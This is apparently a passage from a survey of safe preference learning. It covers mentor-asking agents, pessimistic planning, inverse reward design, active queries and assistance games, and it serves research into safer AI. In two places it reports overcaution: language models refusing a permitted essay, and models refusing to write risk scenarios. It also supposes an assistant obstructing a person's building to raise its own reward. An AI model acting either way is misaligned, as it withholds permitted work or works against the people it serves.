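Suppose a parcel robot is considering eight rules for which parcels it may leave outside, one of which is correct. If it asks the user whenever the remaining rules disagree, each answer eliminates at least one rule, so it asks at most seven times and never makes a mistake. If it instead follows the majority of the remaining rules and learns the right answer afterwards, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most three mistakes and never has to ask. Three mistakes may well be better than seven interruptions when the parcels contain books, but even one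 may be too many when they contain medicine.

The guarantee fails if the correct rule isn't on the list. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient methods only for simple collections of hypotheses, such as short lists. They also describe a variant that allows for the correct rule to be missing, but the number of questions it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

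Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply a similar idea to an agent that acts over a whole lifetime in almost any kind of world. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then chooses the plan with the best worst case across those models.

Suppose a robot can leave medicine on the doorstep or wait to hand it over in person, and rewards run from 0 to 1. Handing it over is worth 0.6 in every model. Leaving it on the doorstep is worth 0.9 in a model with probability 90%, where this is harmless, and 0 in a model with probability 8%, where the heat ruins the medicine. An agent that maximizes average reward leaves it on the doorstep, because that averages at least 0.81. So does a pessimist with β = 0.85, because it considers only the first model.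 A pessimist with β = 0.95 considers both and waits for the user. Similar worst-case planning can be combined with inverse reward design, which treats a designer's written reward function as evidence about the intended one.

The main safety theorem covers dangers that nobody has described to the agent. Take any event that has never happened, and imagine a world that matches the real one until that event and pays nothing forever afterwards. Let w be the probability that the agent initially gives to this imaginary world. Then, with probability at least

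1 − (1 − β) / w,

the agent never causes the event for the first time. Either the mentor, a supervisor who can act on the agent's behalf, causes it first, or it doesn't happen.

The proof mirrors the argument about the ledge, in which the curious agent keeps jumping because it can't rule out a Heaven. Until the event occurs, no observation can count against the imaginary world more than against the real one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the imaginary world under consideration and avoids the event because it can't rule out a Hell.

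By the same formula, if w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires the agent's pessimism, β, to be 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent can begin with a long period in which the mentor makes every decision, which raises its confidence in the true world. Its confidence in the imaginary world rises by the same factor, so if it initially thought that world far less likely than the real one, it still will.

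With enough pessimism, such an agent probably takes only actions that its mentor might have taken, but it can still outperform the mentor by choosing better among them. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

### When doing nothing is the mistake

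A natural objection is that no default action is always safe. Kosoy's paper describes a world in which action a gives a reward of 1 every round and action b leads to a permanent trap, and a second world with the two actions swapped. If a means "do nothing", doing nothing is the best choice in the first world but leads to the trap in the second. Doing nothing when in doubt is therefore a safe rule only where the designer already knows that inaction is harmless. For example, a robot that leaves medicine in the store because it can't decide on an address has made an irreversible mistake if the user needed a dose that night.

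Caution can also become paralysis, as the screwdriver example suggests. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their own definition shows why this can happen, since the rule ranks all available actions equally if each has a worst case of zero. The agent would then have to break the tie arbitrarily, with no preference for inaction.

Cohen and Hutter therefore have the agent hand the decision to the mentor whenever this happens. At each step, the agent also draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If that beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, it defers to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring falls to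 zero.

So the objection holds against an agent that is merely cautious, but not against one that can also ask somebody for help. Cohen and Hutter's theorem gives no number for how often the agent must ask. The agent as defined also can't be run, except with very simple sets of models, because the calculations are intractable.

### How often an agent has to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models asking for help mathematically. In each round, the agent meets a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff for the round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The paper multiplies these payoffs instead of adding them, which gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

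This makes the goal much stricter. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has an excellent average but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Regret here is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require total regret, rather than average regret per round, to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's actions. The payoffs are hidden because in real life people observe whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. This setup suits preference uncertainty well, because a robot can't directly measure how much its user minded something.

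To use the mentor's advice more than once, the agent has to carry it over to similar situations. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a there. The assumption of local generalization is that, for some fixed number L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

In other words, advice from a nearby situation is almost as good as advice for this one. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A doctor's response to a 3 mm spot is probably also right for a 3.1 mm spot. But if the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the two spots aren't similar in the relevant sense, and measuring similarity by size alone would mislead the agent.

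#### Why occasional questions are not enough

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides a line of possible situations into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions has no risk and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't infer which action is safe in one section from which is safe in another.

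Say there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent can only guess there. It guesses wrong about half the time, so it takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions. Each has on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but together they cut the agent's chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would certainly have survived. One question per section would have been enough in this case, but under the theorem the number of sections can grow faster than any number of questions whose share of the rounds shrinks toward zero.

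#### An algorithm that asks when a situation is unfamiliar

The construction needs a mentor whose rule can switch back and forth without limit. Plaut, Zhu and Russell next assume that the mentor's rule belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. For one version of the result, they also assume that new situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. The agent then works as follows:

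1. It keeps a weight on each candidate for the mentor's rule, picks one at random according to the weights, and notes which action that rule recommends.
2. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor regardless of how familiar the situation is, and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have got the answer wrong.
3. It looks through the unfamiliar situations it has already asked about for the nearest one in which the mentor chose the recommended action. If even that one is too far away, it asks and follows the answer.
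4. Otherwise it takes the recommended action.

The weights make mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps the remaining ones small because the agent never acts on advice from a very different situation. When one number is enough to describe a situation, the bound on total regret over T rounds shrinks like T to the power −1/3, and the bound on questions grows like T to the power 5/6. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million rounds are a 1% loss of safety and 100,000 questions.

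### Earning reward in a world with traps

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. The 2025 paper proves that an agent can also earn high reward in a world with irreversible changes and no restarts, while asking for help less and less often. The 2024 paper had left this question open.

Regret now compares the mentor's run with a separate run by the agent from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret grows with every round it spends there. Plaut and colleagues split this regret into the loss from ending up in worse situations and the loss from acting worse in the situations reached. An agent that avoids catastrophe well enough in general can't drift far from the kinds of situations the mentor would be in, so both losses stay small. The total is at most T + 1 times the agent's regret in the catastrophe problem,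 and the method needs no new algorithm.

The bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow like

T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2)),

where n is the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions (n) | Growth of the bound | Share of a million rounds | Rounds until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
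| 1 | T^(3/4) | 3% | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^(7/8) | 18% | 100 million |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 53% | 10^22 |

With one dimension, the agent soon becomes nearly self-sufficient. With ten, the theorem still guarantees this eventually, but at one decision per second, 10^22 rounds would take more than 300 trillion years. The agent has to ask questions throughout the space of situations, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A household has far more than ten relevant features. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that a stock of earlier examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

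The method also depends on measuring perfectly how far a new situation is from earlier ones. If the measure ignores temperature, the robot treats a doorstep in July as identical to the same doorstep in March and doesn't ask for help.

### Kosoy's delegating agent

Kosoy's agent, which came earlier, needs to ask far fewer questions but requires a much simpler world, with finitely many states. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how its advisor behaves. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least some small probability of taking the best action.

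The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it has not discarded implies that the advisor would never take that action here. If one does, the action might be a trap, so the agent delegates the decision to the advisor and watches what the advisor does. It discards hypotheses that become too improbable.

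If the agent looks about H steps ahead, its regret grows like H to the power 3/4 and its number of delegations like H to the power 1/4. Ignoring constants, H = 10,000 gives a regret of 1,000 and only 10 delegations. But the constants grow at least as fast as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so having 100 hypotheses multiplies both figures by more than 1,000.

Kosoy measures the agent's regret against the best possible policy, not against the advisor's. Even if the advisor chooses almost at random among safe actions, the agent will still learn which of them is best, while an agent that always delegated would do badly. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will match its mentor, but they allow infinitely many situations. They argue that allowing this matters because a real agent never sees exactly the same situation twice, whereas an agent in a finite world can eventually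 ask about every state.

### Whether to go looking for unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues' agents ask about unfamiliar situations they happen to meet. In the catastrophe problem, the agent doesn't choose its situations. In the version with rewards, its actions affect where it goes next, but nothing in the algorithm steers it toward unfamiliar situations. The random questions in step 2 are a deliberate search for errors, but they take only the mentor's time, because the agent asks about the situation it is already in. They could also expose a blind spot like the polite user's, if the user answers frankly.

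Kosoy's agent explores by acting on hypotheses that may be false. But it tries an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out, the advisor might take that action.

The closest thing to a theorem in favor of seeking uncertainty concerns an agent called Mentee, from the curiosity paper. Like the thorough agent described earlier, Mentee explores more often when it expects to learn more, but a mentor chooses every action while it explores. Mentee's performance therefore eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, without Mentee trying reckless actions itself. A delivery robot that worked this way would ask to ride along with an experienced driver on the days when it expected to learn most.

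None of these theorems supports an agent that seeks out unclear situations on its own initiative when some mistakes are irreversible, and the curiosity theorem is a reason against doing so without limit. The case for exploring is much stronger where the agent can recover from every mistake, because the standard guarantees then apply and the term for irreversible loss drops out of the earlier calculation of when a probe is worthwhile. The curiosity paper also lists methods of bounded exploration that fall between these cases. One takes only actions that probably leave a way back to the current state, and another enters only states similar to those already observed. Both still depend on correctly predicting which actions are reversible or which states are similar.

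### What the mentor has to supply

A mentor lets these agents escape Heaven or Hell by already knowing, at least in practice, which way not to go. Each result asks for something slightly different:

| Agent | What the mentor must be like | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Safe to follow, but not necessarily expert | At least the mentor's performance in the long run |
| Cohen and Hutter's pessimist | Unlikely to cause the disasters that people fear | The same, and probably no unprecedented event of its own making |
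| Kosoy's delegating agent | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | Close to the best possible performance |
| Plaut and colleagues' two agents | Safe enough to be worth matching, with advice that carries over to similar situations | Close to the mentor's safety and, in the 2025 version, reward |

An agent can satisfy the last row and still cause a catastrophe. If the mentor is 99.9% safe per round, it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe, so even an agent with no regret at all will cause one 63% of the time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that it may be better not to use such an agent if no available mentor is almost always safe.

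The mentor's job also differs from that of the person with the off switch, who judges a plan the robot proposes. A mentor shows what they would do. Cohen and Hutter argue that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is too complicated for them to stumble into, even though they wouldn't recognize it as dangerous if they saw it. Asking "What would you do here?" can therefore be safer than asking "May I do this?" But it limits the agent to the sort of thing people already do, which is a drawback if the agent was supposed to find something better.

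These models also treat the mentor's policy as fixed. The mentor answers the 100,000th question by the same rule as the first, without tiring or being influenced by how or when the agent asks. If the mentor is a professional rather than the user, the agent learns what the professional would do with the parcel, and no theorem here guarantees that the user would want the same.

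## Simulation experiments: cautious agents, asking agents and imagined cases

Several of the agents with proven guarantees are too slow to run. To see how a working method performs, researchers build a small simulated world, write a reward function for a simulated person, and hide that function from the agent. They can then measure exactly how well the agent serves the person. They can also put a cautious agent and one that asks questions in the same danger without hurting anybody. Much of this work dates from 2017 to 2020, when the worlds were mostly grids and simple games.

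### Avoiding terrain the designer never considered

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She pictures maps of dirt and grass and doesn't think of lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. A robot that takes the function literally will drive through lava whenever that is the shortest way.

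Their robot instead treats Alice's function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behavior in the training world, the one they had in mind:

P(written function | true function) ∝ exp(β · R),

where R is the average true reward of the behavior that the written function produces in training, and β again stands for how reliable the person is. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to get probabilities for the true function. With no lava on the training maps, a function with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behavior there as one with no penalty, or even a bonus. Alice's function is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot stays as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

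Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful, for the reason given in the section on decision theory. Suppose the target is worth 1, the shortest path crosses one patch of lava, and a detour around it reduces the reward by 0.3. If the lava is equally likely to be worth −1, 0 or +1, the short path averages 1 and the detour 0.7, so a robot that maximizes the average drives across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case among reward functions drawn from its beliefs. The short path then scores 0 and the detour still scores 0.7, so the robot goes around.

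Two details of the worst-case rule made a large difference. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole path, because the whole-path version needs a single sampled reward function that gives low rewards to every kind of terrain. The rule also needs a reference point, since rewards have no natural zero. A robot that measures rewards against its starting position tends to stay put when it is very unsure. Measuring against the average behavior in training worked best, which the researchers attribute to how closely the test maps resembled the training maps.

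The experiment used a grid called Lavaland and measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the two easier versions, the robot had direct indicators of terrain, and the cautious robot reliably avoided lava. One of these versions had two sensors that agreed in training, but at test time one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The cautious robot headed for a target on which both sensors agreed. In the harder versions, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each patch of ground and had no indicator for lava. The cautious robot still avoided lava well when Alice's function used those numbers directly. When her function relied on a program that had to label every patch as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse because the program sometimes labeled lava as the target.

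Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot would also avoid a pot of gold. If the unfamiliar patch in the example is worth +1, the robot still takes the detour and gives up 1.3. Lavaland doesn't measure how large this loss would be in practice, because lava was the only new terrain and the score counted only lava. The loss could be large in a household, where most new things are harmless.

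The researchers also simulated Alice, and in the easier versions they drew her reward function at random. The results therefore don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes that the formula assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to improving on pure caution.

### Asking the designer to compare

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaced the designer's single reward function with a series of questions. In the paper's example, Alice is setting up an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her best option in training is a nonstop flight for $7, and she adjusts the reward function until the assistant picks it. Because the assistant never wrongly chose an overnight flight, she forgets to penalize them, and it later buys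 her one. Inverse reward design can't correct this, because it learns from her function only that the $7 flight was the best.

The active version asks Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, so the system infers that she would pay more than $2 extra to avoid flying overnight. She would never have revealed this by correcting the assistant until it did what she wanted, because both flights are worse than the $7 one.

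The system picks the question with the highest expected information gain. It calculates this as its uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her true reward function. Because of the subtraction, the system avoids questions whose answers are unpredictable only because Alice herself would be torn.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with 20 questions to a simulated designer, usually with a million candidate reward functions, and scored the results in 100 new environments. One world offered 100 flights, each described by 20 numbers. The other was a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects, some "hot" (to approach) and some "cold" (to avoid). Asking the designer to choose from small sets of reward functions beat ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, even when the questions were random. Selected questions did substantially better than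 random ones. Their advantage grew as the designer answered more of them, probably because a random question seldom addresses the little uncertainty that remains.

In another test, the designer's true reward function included interactions between features, but the system assumed a weighted sum of the features. The system became confident about what the designer wanted and still performed badly. An agent that looks for its own uncertainty would have found little left to ask about. Once the system allowed for interactions, it learned well from the same simple kind of question.

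The method can't learn about a feature that is absent from the training environment, so it would not have asked Alice about lava. The simulated designer's mistakes also had exactly the form and rate that the system assumed, which is the most favorable case for the method. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, a 2023 follow-up, combines such questions with cautious planning.

### Asking permission for side effects

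An agent may know its task and still be unsure what it is allowed to change while doing it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh studied this problem in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018). Their agent changes only the features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly allowed it to change, and it can ask about a limited number of others. It chooses the questions that minimize its worst-case regret, which is the most it could still lose by leaving alone something it was free to change.

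Suppose the parcel robot needs 10 minutes to reach the door by the path, 4 minutes across the lawn, or 7 minutes if it moves the trash bins. It can ask only one question. If it asks about the bins, it might still lose 6 minutes by avoiding a lawn it could have crossed. It asks about the lawn instead, because then the most it can lose is the 3 minutes that moving the bins would have saved.

This rule needs no probabilities, which helps when the agent has no basis for estimating them, but it can waste a question when the agent can estimate them. For example, if there is a 5% chance that the user allows walking on the lawn and a 50% chance that the user allows moving the bins, asking about the lawn saves 0.3 minutes on average and asking about the bins saves 1.5.

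In simulation, the method found its questions much faster than a more exhaustive search and chose better ones than the best earlier rule of thumb. In 2012, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* had already compared minimizing worst-case regret with maximizing worst-case reward as ways for an agent to choose its behavior while still asking questions. Minimizing regret produced behavior much closer to the best possible. It also lets the agent stop asking once its worst-case regret, the most it could be losing, is acceptably small.

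An agent using the side-effects method never damages a flowerbed that is on its list of features, whether or not it asks about the flowerbed. If nobody put flowerbeds on the list, the method does not protect them.

### Is the most uncertain question the best one?

A more common method is to show a person two short clips of behavior and ask which is better. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained several neural networks to predict the person's choice and asked about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The simplest measure of this disagreement, described in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of networks that predict the person will choose the first clip. It is highest when the networks split evenly. In the 2023 paper, such pairs come from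 recordings, so the agent doesn't have to act in the world to find them.

Christiano and colleagues found that choosing the most uncertain pairs made performance worse in some tasks. They called their method a crude approximation and thought value of information would be a better guide.

*Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019), an Oxford master's thesis, tested seven possible explanations. Clarke began with CartPole, a game where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A program answered the questions according to the true reward function. Choosing ten pairs at a time hurt performance, apparently because pairs that are informative individually can repeat each other. But even when pairs were chosen one at a time, none of four uncertainty measures did significantly better than random choice. CartPole needs only about 30 answers, and Clarke expected uncertainty estimates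 to be poor until the networks had seen about 50.

The estimates did help, however, when the pool of pairs contained many duplicates. After Clarke doubled the pool by adding 50 copies of a single pair, choosing pairs at random wasted questions on the copies and did much worse, while choosing by uncertainty did almost as well as before.

Clarke then used a 4-by-4 grid with a goal and a patch of lava. About 95% of the clips from a randomly moving agent contained neither, so most questions chosen at random were about clips in which nothing happened. Here, choosing questions by uncertainty did require fewer answers than choosing them at random, although Clarke averaged only three runs.

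Clarke concluded that the method is unlikely to help when a task needs few answers. It also fails when the agent almost never does anything informative, because then there are no good clips to ask about. It should help in the cases between these.

Later results are still mixed. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement in all its experiments because that method had reliably produced the best behavior in an earlier comparison. *LEMUR* (2026) found only a modest gain over random choice, even when the system could pick the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as it needed. The amount of behavior each question covered mattered significantly more than the choice of clips.

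### Judging behavior that hasn't happened

If the agent has never been near the lava, no clip shows it. One answer is to send the agent there, and another is to make the clip up. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, presented a method called ReQueST that makes up the clips. It is the clearest design so far for seeking out uncertainty about human wishes without entering the uncertain situation. It has three steps:

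1. The system learns a world model, which predicts what situations look like and how they change when the agent acts.
2. It uses the model to compose imagined behavior. The user labels each moment as good, unsafe or neutral, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. This repeats until the user is satisfied with the predictions.
3. An agent then plans its actions using the learned rewards.

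Reddy and colleagues wanted to choose the imagined cases by their value of information, but this is impractical to calculate in large worlds, and the system doesn't know where the agent will eventually work. So they used four simpler criteria, and the system composes a separate case for each. The examples come from a car-racing video game.

| Criterion | Reason for asking | Typical imagined case |
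|---|---|---|
| Highest uncertainty | The networks disagree, so the answer is likely to change their predictions | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | The networks may be wrong about what is good | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Lowest predicted reward | Real experience may contain few unsafe moments | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
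| Greatest novelty | Estimates of uncertainty are unreliable early on | The car stands still |

For each criterion, the system looks for the imagined behavior τ with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ),

where J measures how well τ meets the criterion, p is how likely the world model considers τ, and λ sets how much realism counts. With a low λ, the system can invent extreme cases, but the user may not be able to make sense of them.

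The most striking result came from a simple navigation task in which an agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. The agent started near the goal in training and near the trap in the test. Systems that could ask only about real behavior in training learned to recognize none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognize them all, and its agent never entered the trap.

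Choosing questions by highest predicted reward also exposed a mistake before any agent acted on it. In the system's initial examples, positions on the way to the goal were neutral and positions farther up and to the right were good. The system wrongly extended this pattern and predicted high rewards in the top right corner, well past the goal. It therefore asked about that corner, and the simulated user labeled it neutral.

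Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation task so that real behavior in training would rarely reach the trap. When they tested the agents in the training environment instead, ReQueST did no better than the other systems, and sometimes worse. So imagined cases are most useful when the agent will face situations its training didn't cover.

Uncertainty was also not always the most useful criterion. When the researchers removed the criteria one at a time, dropping uncertain cases hurt performance in navigation and handwritten digit recognition, but in car racing, dropping the cases with the lowest predicted reward hurt most. Novel cases helped at first in the digit task but later wasted questions because they kept showing the same few digits.

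#### When the world model is wrong

The method's weak point is its world model, which the experiments tested under favorable conditions. In navigation, the researchers wrote the rules of motion by hand and let the system generate imagined cases at any position on the map, including the trap. In the digit task, they trained the classifier on the digits 5 to 9 and tested it on 0 to 4, but the model that generated the imagined images had been trained on all ten digits.

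Of the three worlds, only car racing required the system to learn how things move. There, the imagined runs became incomprehensible when the system could invent them freely, so the researchers had to start each run from a real image and allow only changes that its learned model predicted. In 2022, *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* compared its own method with ReQueST and gave ReQueST the true physics simulation instead of a learned model.

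A missing fact in the world model can make an otherwise safe question misleading. Suppose the parcel robot imagines leaving medicine on a hot doorstep, but its model doesn't include the effect of heat on medicine. It shows the user a picture of an intact package by the door, and the user approves. The user's preferences were clear, but the robot asked about a world in which heat does no harm. More questions of this kind would make the robot more confident without correcting its error.

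Reddy and colleagues collected data for learning the world model by having an agent act at random, which could lead it into unsafe situations. They point out that one model can serve many later tasks, so these risks need to be taken only once. They also note that recordings of careful experts or of past accidents could replace the random behavior.

The simulated users also answered by looking up the true reward. Real users may be unable to judge an imagined case when its consequences take years to appear, as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge for public transit systems and long courses of drugs.

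### Generating hard cases for written rules

Language models make it much easier to imagine hard cases, because a case can be a paragraph of text. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used such cases to look for gaps in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The researchers sought out these cases themselves rather than leaving the models to do so.

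They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three language models then wrote requests that put the two values of each pair in conflict, along with versions in which the user leans toward one side, which produced more than 410,000 scenarios. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph with no caveats promising that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs.

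Twelve leading models of the time answered the scenarios. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. The method resembles asking about the clips on which several networks disagree, except that it compares finished models instead of copies of one network.

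Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement pointed to problems in the rules by checking the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote.

| Scenarios | At least one of the five models fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

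The last column is the most informative. If five models give very different answers that all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies the rules. In one such case, the specification told models to assume users have good intentions and to avoid giving dangerous help. These two rules conflicted when a request had both a legitimate and a harmful use.

The judges often disagreed, with any two giving the same verdict in about 68% to 77% of cases. One judge accepted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, because nothing in it was false, while another rejected it for the omissions. Zhang and colleagues treat such splits as further signs of unclear rules. That is plausible, but the splits also make the figures depend on who judges. All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement when judged by majority vote, but in 49.4%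 when one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer.

Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the researchers read the specification as allowing it. A search based on disagreement alone would have missed this case. The scenarios underrepresent serious biological and chemical risks, because the models asked to write those scenarios often refused.

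No members of the public judged these scenarios. The method finds cases where the rules don't determine what a model should do, but someone still has to decide what people want in those cases.

### Learning while helping

In most of the experiments so far, the system first learns what the person wants and then acts on it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues argued against separating these two steps. In their example, a robot has to bake a pie but doesn't know which filling the user wants, and the user is busy. The robot can make the dough first, since every pie needs dough, and find out about the filling when the user is free. A system that had to finish learning before it acted would do nothing until then.

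Shah and colleagues also showed that when the person behaves in a fixed, known way, an assistance game reduces to a standard single-agent problem in which what the person wants is hidden. The agent can then treat asking as one action among many. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) builds on this work and adds that an assistant that learns while it acts can reduce its uncertainty where that matters for its decisions. In the earlier example, such a robot would ask about the address and not about the wrapping paper.

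Some simulated assistants had already learned behavior of this kind. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), an assistant and its partner earned one point for each object of the right kind and lost one for each wrong object, but only the partner knew which kind was right. One experiment limited what the assistant could see, to test whether it would act to gather information. The pair earned 4.7 points on average, including 1.9 from the assistant.

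#### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, solved assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400. A person sees the plan of a house on a small grid, and an assistant helps build it without seeing the plan. Both earn 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong change.

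PPO, a standard learning method, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even with several improvements to the method, the assistant built only about 7% of the house. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant would gain by stopping the person from building.

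Their own method separates predicting from acting. One neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses those estimates to try out sequences of actions. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158.

Everything depends on how the simulated person behaves, so the researchers compared eight versions, using recordings of five people. Versions that simply pursued the goal built much faster than real people and produced the worst assistants. The best ones combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. With one of these, Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with two trained more like today's language models:

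| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the person would do next | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The experiments didn't include full training on human comparisons, the usual next stage for language models, because single moves, such as a step to the left, are hard to judge.

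Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the new assistant and with an expert human, in varying order. Participants rated the new assistant 3.1 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained one and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. With only 16 participants, the exact scores are uncertain, but the trial shows that an assistant trained entirely with a simulated person can help real people.

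The assistant can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, so it can't ask questions. It learns by watching and by being corrected. In one case it built the walls too high, the person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the rest. The mistake worked much like a probe, and it did little harm because anyone can remove a misplaced block. The participants had the finished house displayed in front of them, so they never had to work out what they wanted.

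Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. One model would play a user whose task the assistant doesn't know at first, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions because it would be rewarded for the whole conversation rather than a single reply.

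## Studies with people: which questions they can answer and what asking costs them

The simulated users in the last section answered by looking up a reward function. Real people have to work out what they think, and some questions are too hard for them. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot that clears plates and needs to know how fast to move. It considers every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second equally likely. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second would split these possibilities in half, but hardly anyone could see the difference.

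### Easy questions and informative ones

Volume removal, a popular method, leads to questions like this. It picks the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate reward functions, regardless of whether the user can answer it. Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking the user to choose between two identical movements scores at least as high on this measure as any other question, because the robot can't predict the user's choice. The method had worked in practice only because its search tended to settle on a different question.

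They replaced it with expected information gain, calculated as for Mindermann and colleagues' flight-buying assistant, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the user's own:

gain = H(answer) − Σᵣ P(r) · H(answer | r),

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose the robot thinks the user is equally likely to want slow or fast movement. With made-up but plausible rates of correct answers, three questions compare as follows:

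| Question | How people answer | Robot's uncertainty | User's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second? | 55% pick the speed that suits them | 1 bit | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 2 or 8 meters per second? | 95% pick the speed that suits them | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Carry the plate or throw it? | 99% say "carry", whatever speed they like | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

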